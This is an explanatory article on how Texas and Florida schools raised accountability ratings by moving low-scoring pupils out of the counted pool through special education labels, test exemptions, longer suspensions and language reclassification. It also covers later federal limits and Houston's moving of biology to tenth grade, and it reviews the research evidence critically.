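# How schools raised their test ratings by reclassifying and excluding low scorers

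## How exempting pupils raised school ratings in Texas, 1993–1998

Under a school accountability system, a state rates its schools on their pupils' test results and attaches money, sanctions or just publicity to the ratings. The number of US states with a system that had consequences for schools rose from five in 1994 to 36 by 2000, according to *When Does Accountability Work?*, a 2016 Education Next article by the economist David Deming and three colleagues. The rules often leave some pupils' scores out of the rating, usually for respectable reasons. A school can therefore raise its rating by teaching its pupils more or by changing which pupils count. Some schools changed which pupils counted, mostly by giving low scorers a status that excluded their scores. Most of the evidence for this comes from Texas and Florida.

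A state wants its pupils to learn, but learning is hard to measure, so it rates schools by a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for learning. In Texas the main proxy was the pass rate, the share of pupils in the counted pool who passed the state test. The counted pool was the pupils whose scores entered the rating, and it could be much smaller than the number who enrolled at the school or even the number who took the test. The pass rate is a crude proxy even when nobody tampers with it, because it doesn't change when a failing pupil improves but still fails, or when a pupil who already passes improves. It can also change when the counted pool changes, even if no pupil's score does.

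Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become less reliable once people are rewarded for it. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in the 1970s with monetary policy in mind. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, quote his original wording, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse" once it is put under pressure for purposes of control, and add that later writers have read the law more widely. In schools, the regularity is that pupils tend to have learned more where pass rates are higher. Once jobs and reputations depend on the pass rate, some of the difference between two schools' rates may come from what staff did to raise the rate rather than from what pupils learned.

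Gaming means raising the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. The word does not imply intent, which can rarely be proved. Teaching to the test is different, because pupils drilled on the question types most common on the state test still learn something, even if it is narrow and does not carry over to other tests. In *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?*, Klein, Hamilton and colleagues compared gains on the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills (TAAS), with gains on the National Assessment of Educational Progress. Texas fourth-graders improved more in mathematics on the national test than fourth-graders elsewhere, but less than they improved on the TAAS. One would expect such a gap from teaching to the test. Exempting a low scorer, by contrast, raises a school's result without any teaching or any change in the remaining pupils' scores.

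### The Texas rules

Texas introduced its system in 1993. Every public school received one of four ratings: Exemplary, Recognized, Acceptable or Low-performing. The pass rates a school needed appear in the Texas Education Agency's *Accountability Indicators and Standards 1994 to 2002*:

| Rating | 1994 | 1995 | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exemplary | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
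| Recognized | 65% | 70% | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| Acceptable | 25% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% |

Schools below the bottom row were rated Low-performing. A school had to reach the threshold separately in reading, writing and mathematics, both for all its pupils together and for each of four subgroups (white, African American, Hispanic and economically disadvantaged) that made up at least a tenth of the school. The weakest combination of group and subject set the rating. In 1998, a school where 85% of all pupils passed mathematics but only 78% of Hispanic pupils did would miss the Recognized rating. Attendance and dropout rates also counted, but those standards barely changed while the required pass rates rose.

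Newspapers printed the ratings across full pages, according to the Education Next article by Deming and colleagues. A school rated Low-performing faced an evaluation that could lead to layoffs or closure.

The best source on whose scores counted is the Texas Education Agency's *Expanding the Scope of the Texas Public School Accountability System* (1997). Almost two million pupils were in the tested grades in spring 1996, and the agency used the scores of about three quarters of them. The first and last figures below were calculated by subtraction from the others, and the percentages do not quite sum to 100 because of rounding.

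| Pupils in tested grades, spring 1996 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Counted in ratings | 1,478,614 | 74% |
| In special education, took the test, not counted | 154,172 | 8% |
| In special education, exempt from the test | 109,999 | 6% |
| Moved into the district after late October | 123,156 | 6% |
| Limited English, exempt from the test | 65,231 | 3% |
| Took the Spanish version | 32,196 | 2% |
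| Absent and others | 33,264 | 2% |

Without these exemptions, schools with many newcomers, recent immigrants or disabled pupils would have received worse ratings because of whom they enrolled. A district has had little chance to teach a child who arrives in February, and a test in English is a poor measure of the mathematics of a child who cannot yet read English. Mobile pupils scored lower even after the agency allowed for their earlier results and family circumstances. Exempting pupils with limited English proficiency (LEP, the official label for those still learning the language) was common, and 35 of 43 states did so in a 1996 survey that the agency cites.

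The agency kept special education scores out of the ratings partly so that districts would feel free to test more disabled pupils. The share of these pupils taking at least one test rose from 46% to 56% in a year. The agency also conceded that the rule might create an "inadvertent incentive" to identify pupils for special education, and that this might explain part of the programme's recent growth. The number of pupils in special education in Texas rose 33% between 1991–92 and 1996–97, while total enrolment rose 11%. But the programme had been growing for at least 15 years, since well before the ratings existed, so the rise alone is weak evidence that the rule led schools to identify more pupils.

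Local committees made most of these decisions. One committee decided whether a pupil in special education would take the test, and another decided for LEP pupils. In the Richardson region, almost 60% of LEP pupils were exempt from both the English and the Spanish test, compared with under 30% in the El Paso and San Antonio regions. As the agency points out, some of that variation reflects differences in home languages and programmes, and some may reflect local habit. State officials compared exemption counts with enrolment records and investigated discrepancies, but only after they had published the ratings.

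The agency also calculated what the ratings would have been with every available TAAS score included. Of 5,937 schools, 1,000 would have dropped at least one level. Adding the special education scores alone would have lowered 789. Changing which scores counted mattered most near the top of the scale. The number of Recognized schools would have fallen from 1,299 to 749, while the number of Low-performing schools would have grown only from 119 to 167. These figures measure how much the ratings depended on exclusions of every kind, including honest ones, so they are not an estimate of gaming. The Texas Education Agency's *Student Performance* confirms that the 1998 accountability results still left out special education pupils and late movers. Texas changed the special education rule in 1999.

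### Why a few exemptions can matter so much

In 1996, a school needed a 70% pass rate to be rated Recognized, so a school with 300 counted pupils needed 210 passes. Suppose its staff expected 204, or 68%. If each pupil's result were an independent draw, the number of passes would have a standard deviation of about eight pupils, or 2.7 percentage points. On a normal curve, the school's chance of reaching 210 would be about 23%.

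Now suppose the school exempts six pupils who were sure to fail. The expected number of passes is still 204, but only 294 pupils now count, and 70% of 294 is 205.8. The school is therefore less than two passes short, and its chance of a Recognized rating is about 41%. If it exempts nine pupils, 291 count, the expected pass rate is 204/291, or 70.1%, and the chance is about 51%. Exempting 3% of the pupils has more than doubled the chance of the higher rating, although no pupil has learned more.

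Berry Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, formalized this as a model of what school administrators stand to gain. The central quantity is the marginal benefit of an exemption: how much the probability of the higher rating goes up when one more pupil leaves the pool. In the simplest case, with a single threshold and a normal curve, it comes to roughly

marginal benefit ≈ (T − q) × f(z) ÷ s

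Here T is the threshold, q is the chance that the exempted pupil would have passed, and s is the standard deviation of the number of passes (about 8.1 in the example). The variable z is the gap, in standard deviations, between the passes the school needs and the passes it expects, and f(z) is the height of the bell curve at z.

For the first exemption in the example, T is 0.70, q is zero and f(z) is about 0.30, so the exemption raises the school's probability of reaching the threshold by about 2.6 percentage points. The gain is largest, at about 3.5 points, at the centre of the curve, where the school expects to land exactly on the threshold. Far from the centre, an exemption has almost no effect. A school of the same size that expects 60% to pass has about one chance in 5,000 of reaching 70%, and nine exemptions raise that only to about a quarter of one per cent. A school that expects 80%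 to pass is already safe. The incentive to exempt pupils is therefore concentrated near thresholds, and can differ greatly between schools with similar pupils.

The formula also implies that a school can gain by exempting any pupil whose chance of passing is below the threshold, even one who might well have passed. The benefit is negative for a strong pupil, so the school does better to count that pupil's score. Because s is smaller in a small school, each exemption there is worth more.

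A school earns the rating only if every subgroup of pupils clears the threshold. Suppose the white pupils are comfortably above it and the Hispanic pupils are just short. Exempting a Hispanic pupil who would fail may then earn the school the rating, while exempting a white pupil who would fail makes almost no difference. If a third subgroup is too far below the threshold to reach it, neither exemption helps. The incentive to exempt pupils therefore differs between subgroups in the same school and year, which is useful for research.

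### Two tests of the incentive

Berry Cullen and Reback first compare subgroups of pupils within the same school, because a school with many exemptions may just have many disabled pupils. They test whether exemption rates changed differently for the subgroups whose exemptions, according to their model, would benefit the school more.

This design controls for anything that affects a whole school, such as a new principal or a more zealous diagnostician, but not for anything specific to one group. A group holds down its school's rating because its scores are low, and low scores are also a legitimate reason to check whether a child has a learning disability. Some of what looks like gaming could therefore be honest diagnosis that happened to match the school's incentive.

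The second test compared changes in exemption rates across schools and across versions of the rating rules. The thresholds kept rising and pass rates rose too, so a school could be far from any threshold one year and very close to one the next. From the two tests together, Berry Cullen and Reback found "a moderate degree of strategic behavior".

Deming and colleagues later studied the same behaviour using records on individual pupils. They compared year groups in the same Texas high school, some from when the school was close to the threshold for a rating and some from when it was safely between thresholds. They defined low scorers as pupils who had failed an eighth-grade exam. In schools with a chance of being rated Recognized, low scorers who had not been in special education in eighth grade were 2.4 percentage points more likely to be in it by tenth grade. The usual rate was 2%, so the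 pressure more than doubled it. High scorers in the same schools became 0.5 points less likely to be classified as special education pupils. This drop is small, but a general enthusiasm for diagnosis would not easily explain it, and it fits the rating formula, which gave schools a reason to keep strong pupils' scores in the count.

Relabelling was more common in schools where only a few pupils had failed in eighth grade. Schools near the Recognized line averaged 114 pupils in the year group, and 84% had passed eighth-grade mathematics, so relabelling a handful could be enough to reach the rating. Schools in danger of a Low-performing rating averaged 212 pupils with a pass rate of 56%, so they had too many failing pupils to relabel. According to the Education Next article, the pressure on these schools led to higher scores and more mathematics courses, whereas low scorers in the schools chasing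 Recognized went on to earn less as adults. Schools apparently relabelled pupils or taught them more depending on which was easier.

### How much of the Texas gains this explains

Statewide figures suggest that most of the rise in Texas pass rates did not come from schools gaming the ratings. The Texas Education Agency's *1998 Comprehensive Biennial Report on Texas Public Schools* puts the share of pupils passing every test they took at over 77% in 1998, up 21 percentage points in four years. Over the first three of those years, special education grew only from 11% to 12% of all Texas pupils, by the agency's count. Even if all the added pupils would have failed, excluding them would have raised the pass rate by only about one percentage point.

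Haney (2000) argued for a much bigger effect, calling the gains "more illusory than real" in *The Myth of the Texas Miracle in Education*. He suspected that they came partly from special education and partly from dropouts and pupils held back in ninth grade, who never reached the tenth-grade test. He told a reporter he guessed that at least half of the apparent increase was a mirage. In his article he was more cautious, attributing at most 5 points of the 20-point rise to dropping out and repeating a grade, and 2 points to special education.

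Toenjes and Dworkin (2002), in *Are Increasing Test Scores in Texas Really a Myth*, redid Haney's calculation with his own enrolment figures. Haney had divided the number of pupils in grade 11 by the number in grade 6 five years earlier to estimate how many stayed in school long enough to take the test. He reported how much this ratio varied over the 1990s, but not whether it rose or fell. Between 1994 and 1998 it rose from 0.811 to 0.834. By Haney's logic, more weak pupils were reaching the test by 1998, so the true improvement was about 2 points larger than it looked. This cancels the 2 points subtracted for special education, so on this reckoning exclusions account for none of the rise in the tenth-grade pass rate from 52% to 72%.

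Toenjes and Dworkin have the stronger argument about direction, but their estimate of zero is rough. The ratio also rises when families with teenagers move to Texas or when pupils repeat grade 11, and neither is related to whether schools were keeping weak pupils away from the test. Their total still includes the 2 points for special education, but something else offsets them. Toenjes and Dworkin accept that more tenth-graders entered special education and leave open whether they belonged there.

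A statewide average would hardly show the effect Berry Cullen and Reback were looking for, because most Texas schools were nowhere near a threshold and had little reason to exempt anyone. Schools near a threshold had more reason to do so, but they needed to exempt only a few pupils. In the worked example, nine exemptions raised one school's pass rate by 2.1 points.

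## Special education labels and suspensions in Florida, 1991–2000

Florida's state test counted toward school ratings in only some grades, so researchers could compare those grades with the rest. Pupils took the Florida Comprehensive Assessment Test (FCAT) in reading in grades 4, 8 and 10 and in mathematics in grades 5, 8 and 10. According to the Florida Department of Education's *History of Florida's Statewide Assessment Program*, the first round, in February 1997, was a field test of the questions. Schools and parents first received results in 1998. In 1999, the state began using the results to grade every school from A to F.

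Before 1999 the state sorted schools into four groups using other, nationally standardised tests, and a poor result had few consequences beyond embarrassment. Under the new grades, top schools and those that improved a lot received up to $100 per pupil. Pupils at a school with two Fs in four years could take a voucher worth about $4,000 to a private school, as Education Week (1999) reported, though at first only two elementary schools, both in Pensacola, met that condition.

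When grading schools, the state counted pupils who followed the standard curriculum and had been at the same school in both October and February, according to the Florida Senate's *School Grading and Opportunity Scholarships* (2000). It left out most pupils in special education and pupils in their first two years of English-language classes. In grade 4 in 2000, about 80% of some 184,000 test records counted, and the special education exclusion alone removed 13% of the records.

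Pupils with speech impairments still counted towards a school's rating, as did those taught at home or in hospital. The exempt categories included deafness and blindness, but also specific learning disability, where diagnosis leaves more room for judgement. By 2002–03 that category covered 46% of Florida's pupils with disabilities, according to figures in *Exceptional Student Education Population Grows Dramatically* (2003), a report by OPPAGA, the state legislature's research and auditing office. Exempt pupils could still take the test, and many did, but as in Texas their scores were left out of the rating. Participation among pupils with disabilities ranged from 50% to 79% in 1998–99, depending on the grade and subject, according to OPPAGA's *State's Testing Participation Goal Unmet in Fast-Growing Exceptional Education Program* (1999).

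### Disability labels

Figlio and Getzler (2002), in *Accountability, Ability and Disability*, asked whether schools gave more pupils exempt labels once testing began. Simply comparing the years before and after could mislead, because the pupils change. If more families with disabled children move into a district, the share of labelled pupils rises even if no school has changed its practice. Figlio and Getzler therefore used pupil fixed effects, which compare each child only with the same child in other years. This removes the influence of anything constant about the child, such as a lifelong disability or family background, so the estimate depends on when children gained or lost a label during the period.

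Figlio and Getzler used records of every pupil from kindergarten to eighth grade in six large county districts, which asked to stay anonymous, from 1991–92 to 1998–99. The records contained 4.3 million observations, each covering one pupil for one year. The researchers classed pupils eligible for free school lunches as low-income, and used low income as a rough predictor of low scores.

| Share with an exempt label | Low-income pupils | Better-off pupils | All pupils |
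|---|---|---|---|
| 1991–92 | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 1992–93 | 9.3% | 6.1% | 7.8% |
| 1993–94 | 9.5% | 6.5% | 8.1% |
| 1994–95 | 9.7% | 5.2% | 7.8% |
| 1995–96 | 10.6% | 6.2% | 8.8% |
| 1996–97 (field test) | 11.0% | 7.6% | 9.4% |
| 1997–98 | 11.8% | 7.1% | 9.6% |
| 1998–99 | 13.2% | 7.4% | 10.8% |

The overall share rose by 3.5 percentage points, but 1.5 points of that rise came before any testing. A straight line fitted to the first five years reaches about 9.5% in 1998–99. The actual share was about 1.3 points above that line that year, and around half a point above it in each of the two previous years.

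The best-known figure from Figlio and Getzler's study is a 5.6-point increase in a pupil's chance of having an exempt label, associated with the start of testing. It comes from a regression that made no allowance for any trend. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *How School Administrators Cheat the Accountability Rules* (2003) publicised this number, attributed the whole increase to the tests and left out the results with a trend. When Figlio and Getzler added a general time trend, the increase for better-off pupils shrank from 3.6 points to 1.0, while the increase for low-income pupils was 4.9 points.

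The gap between the two groups is better evidence than the headline figure, because a trend that all pupils share cannot produce it. But the gap is much smaller in the table's raw rates than in the regression. Between the five years before testing and the three years after it began, the average labelled share rose 2.4 percentage points among low-income pupils and 1.3 points among better-off ones. The difference is 1.1 points, compared with 3.9 in the regression.

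Ageing may explain part of the discrepancy between the regression and the raw rates. The regression follows the same children as they grow older, whereas the raw rates cover a group that loses its oldest children each year and gains new kindergartners. More children are labelled as they move through elementary school, and the share rises faster among low-income children. Every child was also older after testing began than before. Adjusting for grade removes only the average effect of ageing. Giving each income group its own time trend should remove more of the effect. In the six counties, that change left the gap at 3.9 points, but in two counties that Figlio and Getzler also analysed separately, it cut the gap from 3.4 points to 1.6.

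The pattern by grade is more convincing, although the change is tiny. Fourth grade was the first high-stakes grade, so a school that wanted to exempt a weak reader had a reason to label the pupil by then. Among pupils without a label in third grade, the share with an exempt label a year later rose from 2.7% before testing began to 2.9% afterward. It rose from 3.3% to 3.8% for low-income pupils and stayed at 1.9% for better-off pupils. The rates barely changed for pupils entering grades 2, 3 and 5. Greater awareness of disability would not obviously affect pupils entering fourth grade more than those entering other grades.

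These extra labels, however, cannot account for most of the 4.9-point regression estimate. By 1998–99, the pupils who had entered fourth grade since testing began were in grades 4 to 6, three of the nine grades in the study. A half-point increase in a third of the grades raises the overall labelling rate for low-income pupils by less than 0.2 points. Schools could also have labelled more pupils in middle school or released fewer from special education, but those changes would have to account for nearly all of the estimate.

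In the two counties, Figlio and Getzler also had pupils' mathematics scores from the previous year. After testing began, the chance of being labelled rose more for pupils with lower scores. Among pupils who already had a disability label, low scorers also became more likely to move from a category that counted to learning disability, which did not. Few pupils switched, but those who did were disproportionately low scorers, which a general enthusiasm for diagnosis would not explain. Labelling also rose about one point more in high-poverty schools, which had more reason to fear a bad rating.

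Testing began in all six counties in the same year, so anything else that changed around 1997 could distort these results. OPPAGA reported that the legislature substantially revised the special education funding formula in 1997, with full effect in 1997–98, although Figlio and Getzler state that special education financing saw no major changes in the period. The old formula had paid districts little extra for disabled pupils who stayed in ordinary classrooms, while the new one paid according to the services a pupil needed, which may have made a label for a mild disability more attractive.

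According to OPPAGA's later figures, the number of pupils with disabilities statewide grew about 8% in 1997–98, faster than in any other year of the 1990s, but only about 3% in 1999–2000, after the first A–F grades. This looks more like a response to funding than to ratings, although the biggest jump in the six counties came in 1998–99, a year after the new funding formula.

Special education was also growing nationwide. Between 1995 and 2000, a state's special education rate averaged about 1.5 percentage points higher after it introduced school ratings or public report cards. Allowing for the national trend shrinks that difference to 0.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. A few extra labels in one grade could easily go unnoticed in state averages, but an effect of several points would be much less likely to. The national figures are therefore stronger evidence against Figlio and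 Getzler's large estimates than against their grade-4 result.

Chicago offers some evidence that schools responded to the incentive. Cohen (2007) explains in *Causes and Consequences of Special Education Placement* that a 1996 policy there left special education scores out of school ratings. Figlio and Getzler cite Brian Jacob's finding that low achievers in Chicago's struggling schools were the pupils most likely to enter special education.

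Figlio later acknowledged that the rise in special education labels might partly reflect children whose disabilities schools had previously missed, as may also have happened in Texas. Longer suspensions in the week of a test are harder to explain innocently.

### Suspensions

*Testing, Crime and Punishment* (Figlio 2005; published in the Journal of Public Economics in 2006) examines whether schools used suspensions to keep low scorers away from the FCAT. Low scorers receive longer suspensions throughout the year, averaging 2.35 days against 1.91 for other pupils, possibly because they commit worse offences. Figlio therefore compared pairs of pupils suspended from the same school for the same incident, using 41,803 incidents at 504 schools between 1996–97 and 1999–2000. In about 60% of these incidents, the two pupils received suspensions of different lengths.

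Comparing the two pupils removes whatever they had in common, such as the strictness of the school. It does not remove differences in blame, and the records do not show who started what. Figlio dealt with this by also comparing times of year and grades. He used the previous year's test scores to pick out low scorers, meaning pupils likely to land in the bottom level of the FCAT. Call G the number of extra days a low scorer receives compared with the other pupil in the incident. If low scorers are usually more at fault, G will be positive, but it should be about the same in every month. If their behaviour gets worse at a particular time of year, G should change in every grade. Figlio's estimate is, in effect,

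extra gap = (G near the test − G at other times, in high-stakes grades) − (G near the test − G at other times, in other grades)

where "near the test" means the testing period and the week before it. Over the three years from 1997–98, the extra gap was 0.60 days, on an average suspension of about two days. The standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary by chance, was 0.28. The usual 95% range therefore runs from 0.06 to 1.15 days, so the effect could be trivial or more than half the length of an average suspension. Allowing for pupils' race, sex and family income left the estimate almost unchanged, at 0.62.

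Some of the gap came from leniency toward stronger pupils. Near the test, higher scorers in high-stakes grades received suspensions about a quarter of a day shorter, relative to other grades. This is consistent with schools' incentives, since a school gains when pupils who are likely to pass take the test. Schools also had reasons to avoid suspensions altogether. The state investigated schools where many pupils missed the test, and under the Florida Statutes' *Student assessment program* (1999), discipline records could affect a school's grade.

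Schools changed the length of suspensions near the test, but not how often they suspended low scorers. In high-stakes grades, low scorers were 2.60 times as likely as higher scorers to be suspended near the test, and 2.57 times as likely during the rest of the year. The University of Florida's press release for the study, *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006), correctly reported that low scorers were "more likely to be suspended at test time", but the difference was almost the same during the rest of the year. The steady ratio makes it unlikely that low scorers were misbehaving more often to get out of the test, though their offences could still have been more serious.

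Longer suspensions were the most likely to keep a pupil out of the results, because pupils who missed only a day or two could take the test on a make-up date. Pupils suspended for a week or more near the test were twice as likely to miss it as other pupils. In the same comparison of pairs, grades and times of year, low scorers' chance of a suspension that long rose by 7.1 points, with a standard error of 3.7. That falls just short of statistical significance at the conventional 5% level.

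Figlio also ran the comparison for 1996–97, when pupils took the field test but schools had nothing to gain from the scores. (Figlio and Getzler had counted that year as part of the testing regime.) The extra gap was −0.01 days, as one would expect if publishing and using the scores caused the later effect. But the standard error was 0.57, so the true gap that year could plausibly have been anywhere from about −1.1 to +1.1 days, a range that includes the 0.60-day gap of the later years.

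Figlio reports that the difference between the two periods, 0.615 days, is significant at the 10% level. His standard errors do not seem to support this. If the two estimates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.277² + 0.569²) ≈ 0.63

The difference is then slightly less than one standard error, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about a third of the time. It would be significant at the 10% level only if the correlation between the two estimates were above 0.8, which is unlikely for incidents from different school years. Figlio adds that the effect was about 25% larger in the last two years, when the stakes were higher, but comparing those years with 1996–97 still relies on the same imprecise estimate. The comparison between grades in the later years is much better evidence than the comparison with 1996–97.

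Low scorers may also have missed the test more often as a result. When a school suspended two pupils for the same incident around the time of the FCAT, the low scorer was 12.3 percentage points less likely than the other to take it. For suspensions at other times of year, the difference was 0.1 points. The sample was small, though, and the 12.3-point difference is significant only at the 14% level.

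Figlio then checked whether schools scored better in years when they punished low scorers unusually harshly around test time. A one-standard-deviation increase in this tendency was associated with rises of 2.3 points in the average reading score and 3.8 in mathematics, where pupils' scores had a standard deviation of over 40. The share of pupils above the bottom level rose by 1.2 percentage points in reading and 1.7 in mathematics. These gains could matter to a school just short of a threshold, but suspensions can hardly have caused all of them.

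Schools suspended 10.7% of pupils at some point in a year. If a tenth of those pupils were out of school near the test, they would make up about 1% of enrolment, and fewer than half of them would be low scorers. Removing those low scorers from the results would raise the share of pupils scoring above the bottom level by only about 0.3 percentage points. Figlio treats the estimates as upper limits because a school that manipulates suspensions may also be trying other ways to raise its scores.

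Suspension records cannot prove what principals intended. "I don't know the degree to which it was deliberate," Figlio told Greifner (2006), in *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says*, though he was confident that it was related to accountability sanctions. Pupils in nearly every grade took standardised tests around the same time, so if principals had removed disruptive pupils to help others concentrate on the test, suspensions should have lengthened in the other grades as well. Jay Greene, an education professor at the University of Arkansas, told Greifner that the study was valid but the effects were relatively minimal.

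A spokeswoman for the state education department replied that keeping low scorers away from the test would no longer help a school, because since 2002 Florida had rewarded improvement instead of overall performance. But under the rules for 2004–05, three components of a school's grade measured pupils' gains, and three others measured the share of pupils who met a fixed standard. A low scorer's absence could still raise that share.

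## What schools did when the rules changed, 1999–2026

In 1999, Texas closed its biggest exemption by counting the test scores of special education pupils in school ratings. But the committee of parents and school staff that planned each disabled pupil's education could still excuse the pupil from the test. These exemptions jumped statewide that year, while absences and exemptions for limited English stayed level.

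### Texas, 1999 and 2001: from labels to exemptions

In *Included To Be Excluded*, Choi, an economist at the University of Texas at Austin, tested whether the new rule caused the jump. The paper is an undated draft, but Choi writes that 24 years have passed since the reform, which places it around 2023.

Texas changed the rule everywhere at once, so Choi had no unaffected schools to use as a comparison. But some schools had more to lose than others. A school with a fifth of its pupils in special education could expect a much bigger drop in its pass rate than a school with a twentieth. Choi therefore estimated, in simplified form,

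outcome = β × (special education share before 1999) × (1 from 1999 on, otherwise 0) + school effect + year effect

The school effect accounts for lasting differences between schools, and the year effect accounts for anything that happened across the whole state. β then measures how far schools with many special education pupils diverged from schools with few after the rule changed. Schools could have responded by giving fewer pupils a special education label, which would have changed the group under study, so Choi followed only pupils labeled before 1999.

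For every extra 10 percentage points in a school's special education share, special education pupils' test participation fell by 7.3 percentage points in reading and 7.0 in mathematics. Roughly 60% of these pupils had taken the test before the reform. At the average school, where about 13% of pupils were in special education, this implies a fall of around nine points.

The pupils who stopped taking the test were mostly the weaker ones. By Choi's rough calculation, pupils in the bottom quarter of past scores at an average school became 36% less likely to be tested, compared with 2% for those in the top quarter. Only about half the sample had past scores, but a comparison of the whole sample by type of disability shows the same pattern. Participation fell much more steeply among pupils with learning disabilities than among those with speech impairments, who tend to score higher. In 1996, by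 contrast, Texas had made exemptions more laborious by requiring schools to give exempt pupils another assessment, and schools then brought both strong and weak pupils back into testing.

The reform appeared to raise average scores because weaker pupils were missing from the average. For each extra 10 points of special education share, the average score of the special education pupils who took the test rose by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The gain disappeared when Choi compared each pupil's scores only with that pupil's own scores in other years.

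Committees at individual schools granted the exemptions, but the share of pupils in special education across the district predicted exemptions better than the school's own share did. Texas rated districts as well as schools, so district leaders may have been pressing schools to exempt pupils. The draft contradicts itself on which schools responded most. It first says low-performing schools did, then reports a response two to three times stronger in the schools with the highest scores.

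Choi also followed 293,739 ninth-graders in special education into adulthood. Each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of students in special education was associated with a drop of 0.7 percentage points in high school graduation and 1.2 points in employment between the ages of 25 and 29. Average earnings fell by about $309 a year, or 2.8%. The losses mainly affected low scorers and pupils in urban districts, the groups that schools had most often kept out of testing.

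These long-run results are less secure than the results on participation. Schools with many special education pupils also had lower scores, so anything else that affected such schools from 1999 could have contributed. The employment records cover only Texas, so people who left the state count as not working. Choi also finds that low scorers became 2.5 percentage points less likely to reach tenth grade on time, and interprets this as pupils dropping out to avoid the tenth-grade test. Pupils repeating ninth grade would produce the same pattern. Official dropout records show no increase in dropping out, but they were unreliable.

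In 2001 Texas banned most test exemptions for special education pupils, though about 8% of them still received one. The ban did little to bring pupils back to the regular test, because the state introduced an alternative test for special education the same year and left its results out of school ratings until 2004. A committee that would once have exempted a weak pupil could now assign the alternative test instead, with the same effect on the school's rating. Even after 2004, the committees decided what counted as a pass on the alternative test.

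### Florida, 1999: choosing the cheaper label

Florida schools had two labels that could take a low scorer out of the ratings, special education and limited English. From 1999, a school that used the special education label risked losing the pupil and the funding, because the state had begun offering private school vouchers to pupils with disabilities. The limited English label, which exempted a pupil for two years, did not make the pupil eligible for a voucher.

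Chakrabarti (2011), in *Vouchers, Responses, and the Test-Taking Population*, examined how schools responded to an F. One more F would lose them pupils to a separate voucher scheme. A school received an F if it missed the minimum standard in all three subjects (reading, mathematics and writing) and a D if it missed only one or two. For schools that failed both reading and mathematics in 1999, the grade therefore depended on whether at least 50% of pupils reached the standard in writing. Schools at 49% and 51% should be much alike apart from their grades, so a sudden difference in their later behaviour is probably a response to the grade.

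In the first year, schools just below the line moved an extra 0.31% of their total enrolment into the exempt English category in grade 4, and 0.36% in grade 3. In a school of 600, that is about two children in each grade. A child who entered English classes in grade 3 would still be exempt in grade 4, the first high-stakes grade. Chakrabarti found no increase in exempt disability labels in any of the three years studied.

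The absence of new disability labels fits the idea that vouchers had made them too costly, but doesn't prove it, since Chakrabarti describes other costs of special education. The estimates also apply only to schools near the line between D and F. Reclassifying two pupils would rarely save one of these schools from an F. The schools could also avoid an F by passing a single subject, and Chakrabarti cites evidence that threatened schools concentrated heavily on writing.

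### When pressure helped pupils and when it hurt them

Pressure on schools did benefit some pupils. In a 2016 study of Texas high schools, Deming and colleagues found that pupils at schools in danger of a Low-performing rating were more likely to attend college and complete a four-year degree than similar pupils at schools under less pressure. At 25, they also earned about 1% more.

At schools within reach of the higher Recognized rating, the pressure had no overall benefit, and low scorers ended up with less education and lower earnings. Choi cites the same research as finding that pressure to reach a higher rating had no significant effect, which is true for the average pupil but leaves out the losses among low scorers.

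The extra special education labels at these schools went to only about one low scorer in 40, so relabelling cannot explain much of the fall in the group's average earnings unless those few pupils' earnings fell enormously. The fall more probably happened because schools that could reach the rating by relabelling a few pupils had less reason to teach the other low scorers well.

A special education label can also help the pupil who receives it, because it brings services as well as an exemption. Texas inadvertently tested how much those services matter when, in 2004, it began monitoring the share of each district's pupils in special education against a target of 8.5%. The target gave districts that had gained by labelling more pupils a reason to label fewer.

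Special education covered about 12% of Texas pupils in 1997. By 2016–17 the share had fallen to 8.9%, according to *Houston ISD Takeover* (Templeton, Friedman and Heller, 2026). The state dropped its target for the share in 2017, and by 2024–25 the share had risen to 15.5%. Templeton and colleagues attribute the rise partly to changes in how schools identify pupils.

Ballis and Heath (2021), in *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education*, compared districts that had been far above the 8.5% target for special education enrolment with districts closer to it. The target sharply reduced enrolment, and pupils exposed to the cuts became less likely to finish high school and to enrol in college. Pupils near the margin of qualifying had evidently benefited from the services. A school in the 1990s that protected its rating by classifying a struggling child as needing special education may therefore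 sometimes have helped the child unintentionally.

### Federal limits on exclusion

Federal law now restricts the exemptions that Texas and Florida once allowed. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 required schools to test at least 95% of their pupils. Its successor, the Every Student Succeeds Act, kept that requirement, which remains in force (Leon, 2026, *Paving the Way for Inclusion by Way of Exclusion from Standardized Testing*). Federal law also still caps at 1% the share of pupils who may take an alternative test, which is reserved for those with the most significant cognitive disabilities. A state that exceeds the cap needs a waiver, and Florida has needed one repeatedly. The cap would have ruled out the large-scale use of an alternative test that Texas allowed in 2001.

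Under the 95% rule, a state calculating the share of pupils who are proficient must divide by the number tested or by 95% of those who should have been tested, whichever is larger. Suppose a school has 300 pupils, of whom 200 would be proficient, and it keeps 30 of the others away from the test. Dividing by the 270 it tested would give 74.1%, but the law requires dividing by 285, which gives 70.2%.

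Large-scale exclusion therefore gains a school little, but excluding the first 5% of students still raises its result. The same school would have scored 66.7% if it had tested everyone. A gain of three and a half points can decide whether a school near a threshold meets it.

The rule also applies only to pupils who are due to take a test. Texas high school pupils take state tests at the end of particular courses, so a school can change who takes a test in a given year by changing who takes the course.

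### Houston, 2023–2026: postponing biology

Texas took over the Houston school district in June 2023, after years of failing ratings at Wheatley High School and misconduct by the elected board. The state appointed Mike Miles as superintendent, and he introduced the New Education System (NES), a programme of scripted lessons, regular teacher coaching and frequent assessment. It covered 85 schools in its first year, and the district added 45 more in 2024–25.

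Most Houston pupils used to take biology, and therefore the state biology test, in ninth grade. *The ‘Houston Miracle’ Shell Game*, a Texas Observer commentary by critics of the takeover, cites a Houston Chronicle report that NES high schools moved the course to tenth grade for everyone except pupils in the advanced class. *The STAAR Strategy*, Reform Austin's summary of a separate Texas Monthly investigation, describes the same change. Schools put the other ninth-graders into Integrated Physics and Chemistry, which has no state test.

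According to Reform Austin, district leaders defended the changes to pupils' courses as support for English learners and under-resourced schools, saying the changes gave pupils more time to build basic skills. That is a reasonable argument for delaying a hard course, as there were reasonable arguments for the old exemptions.

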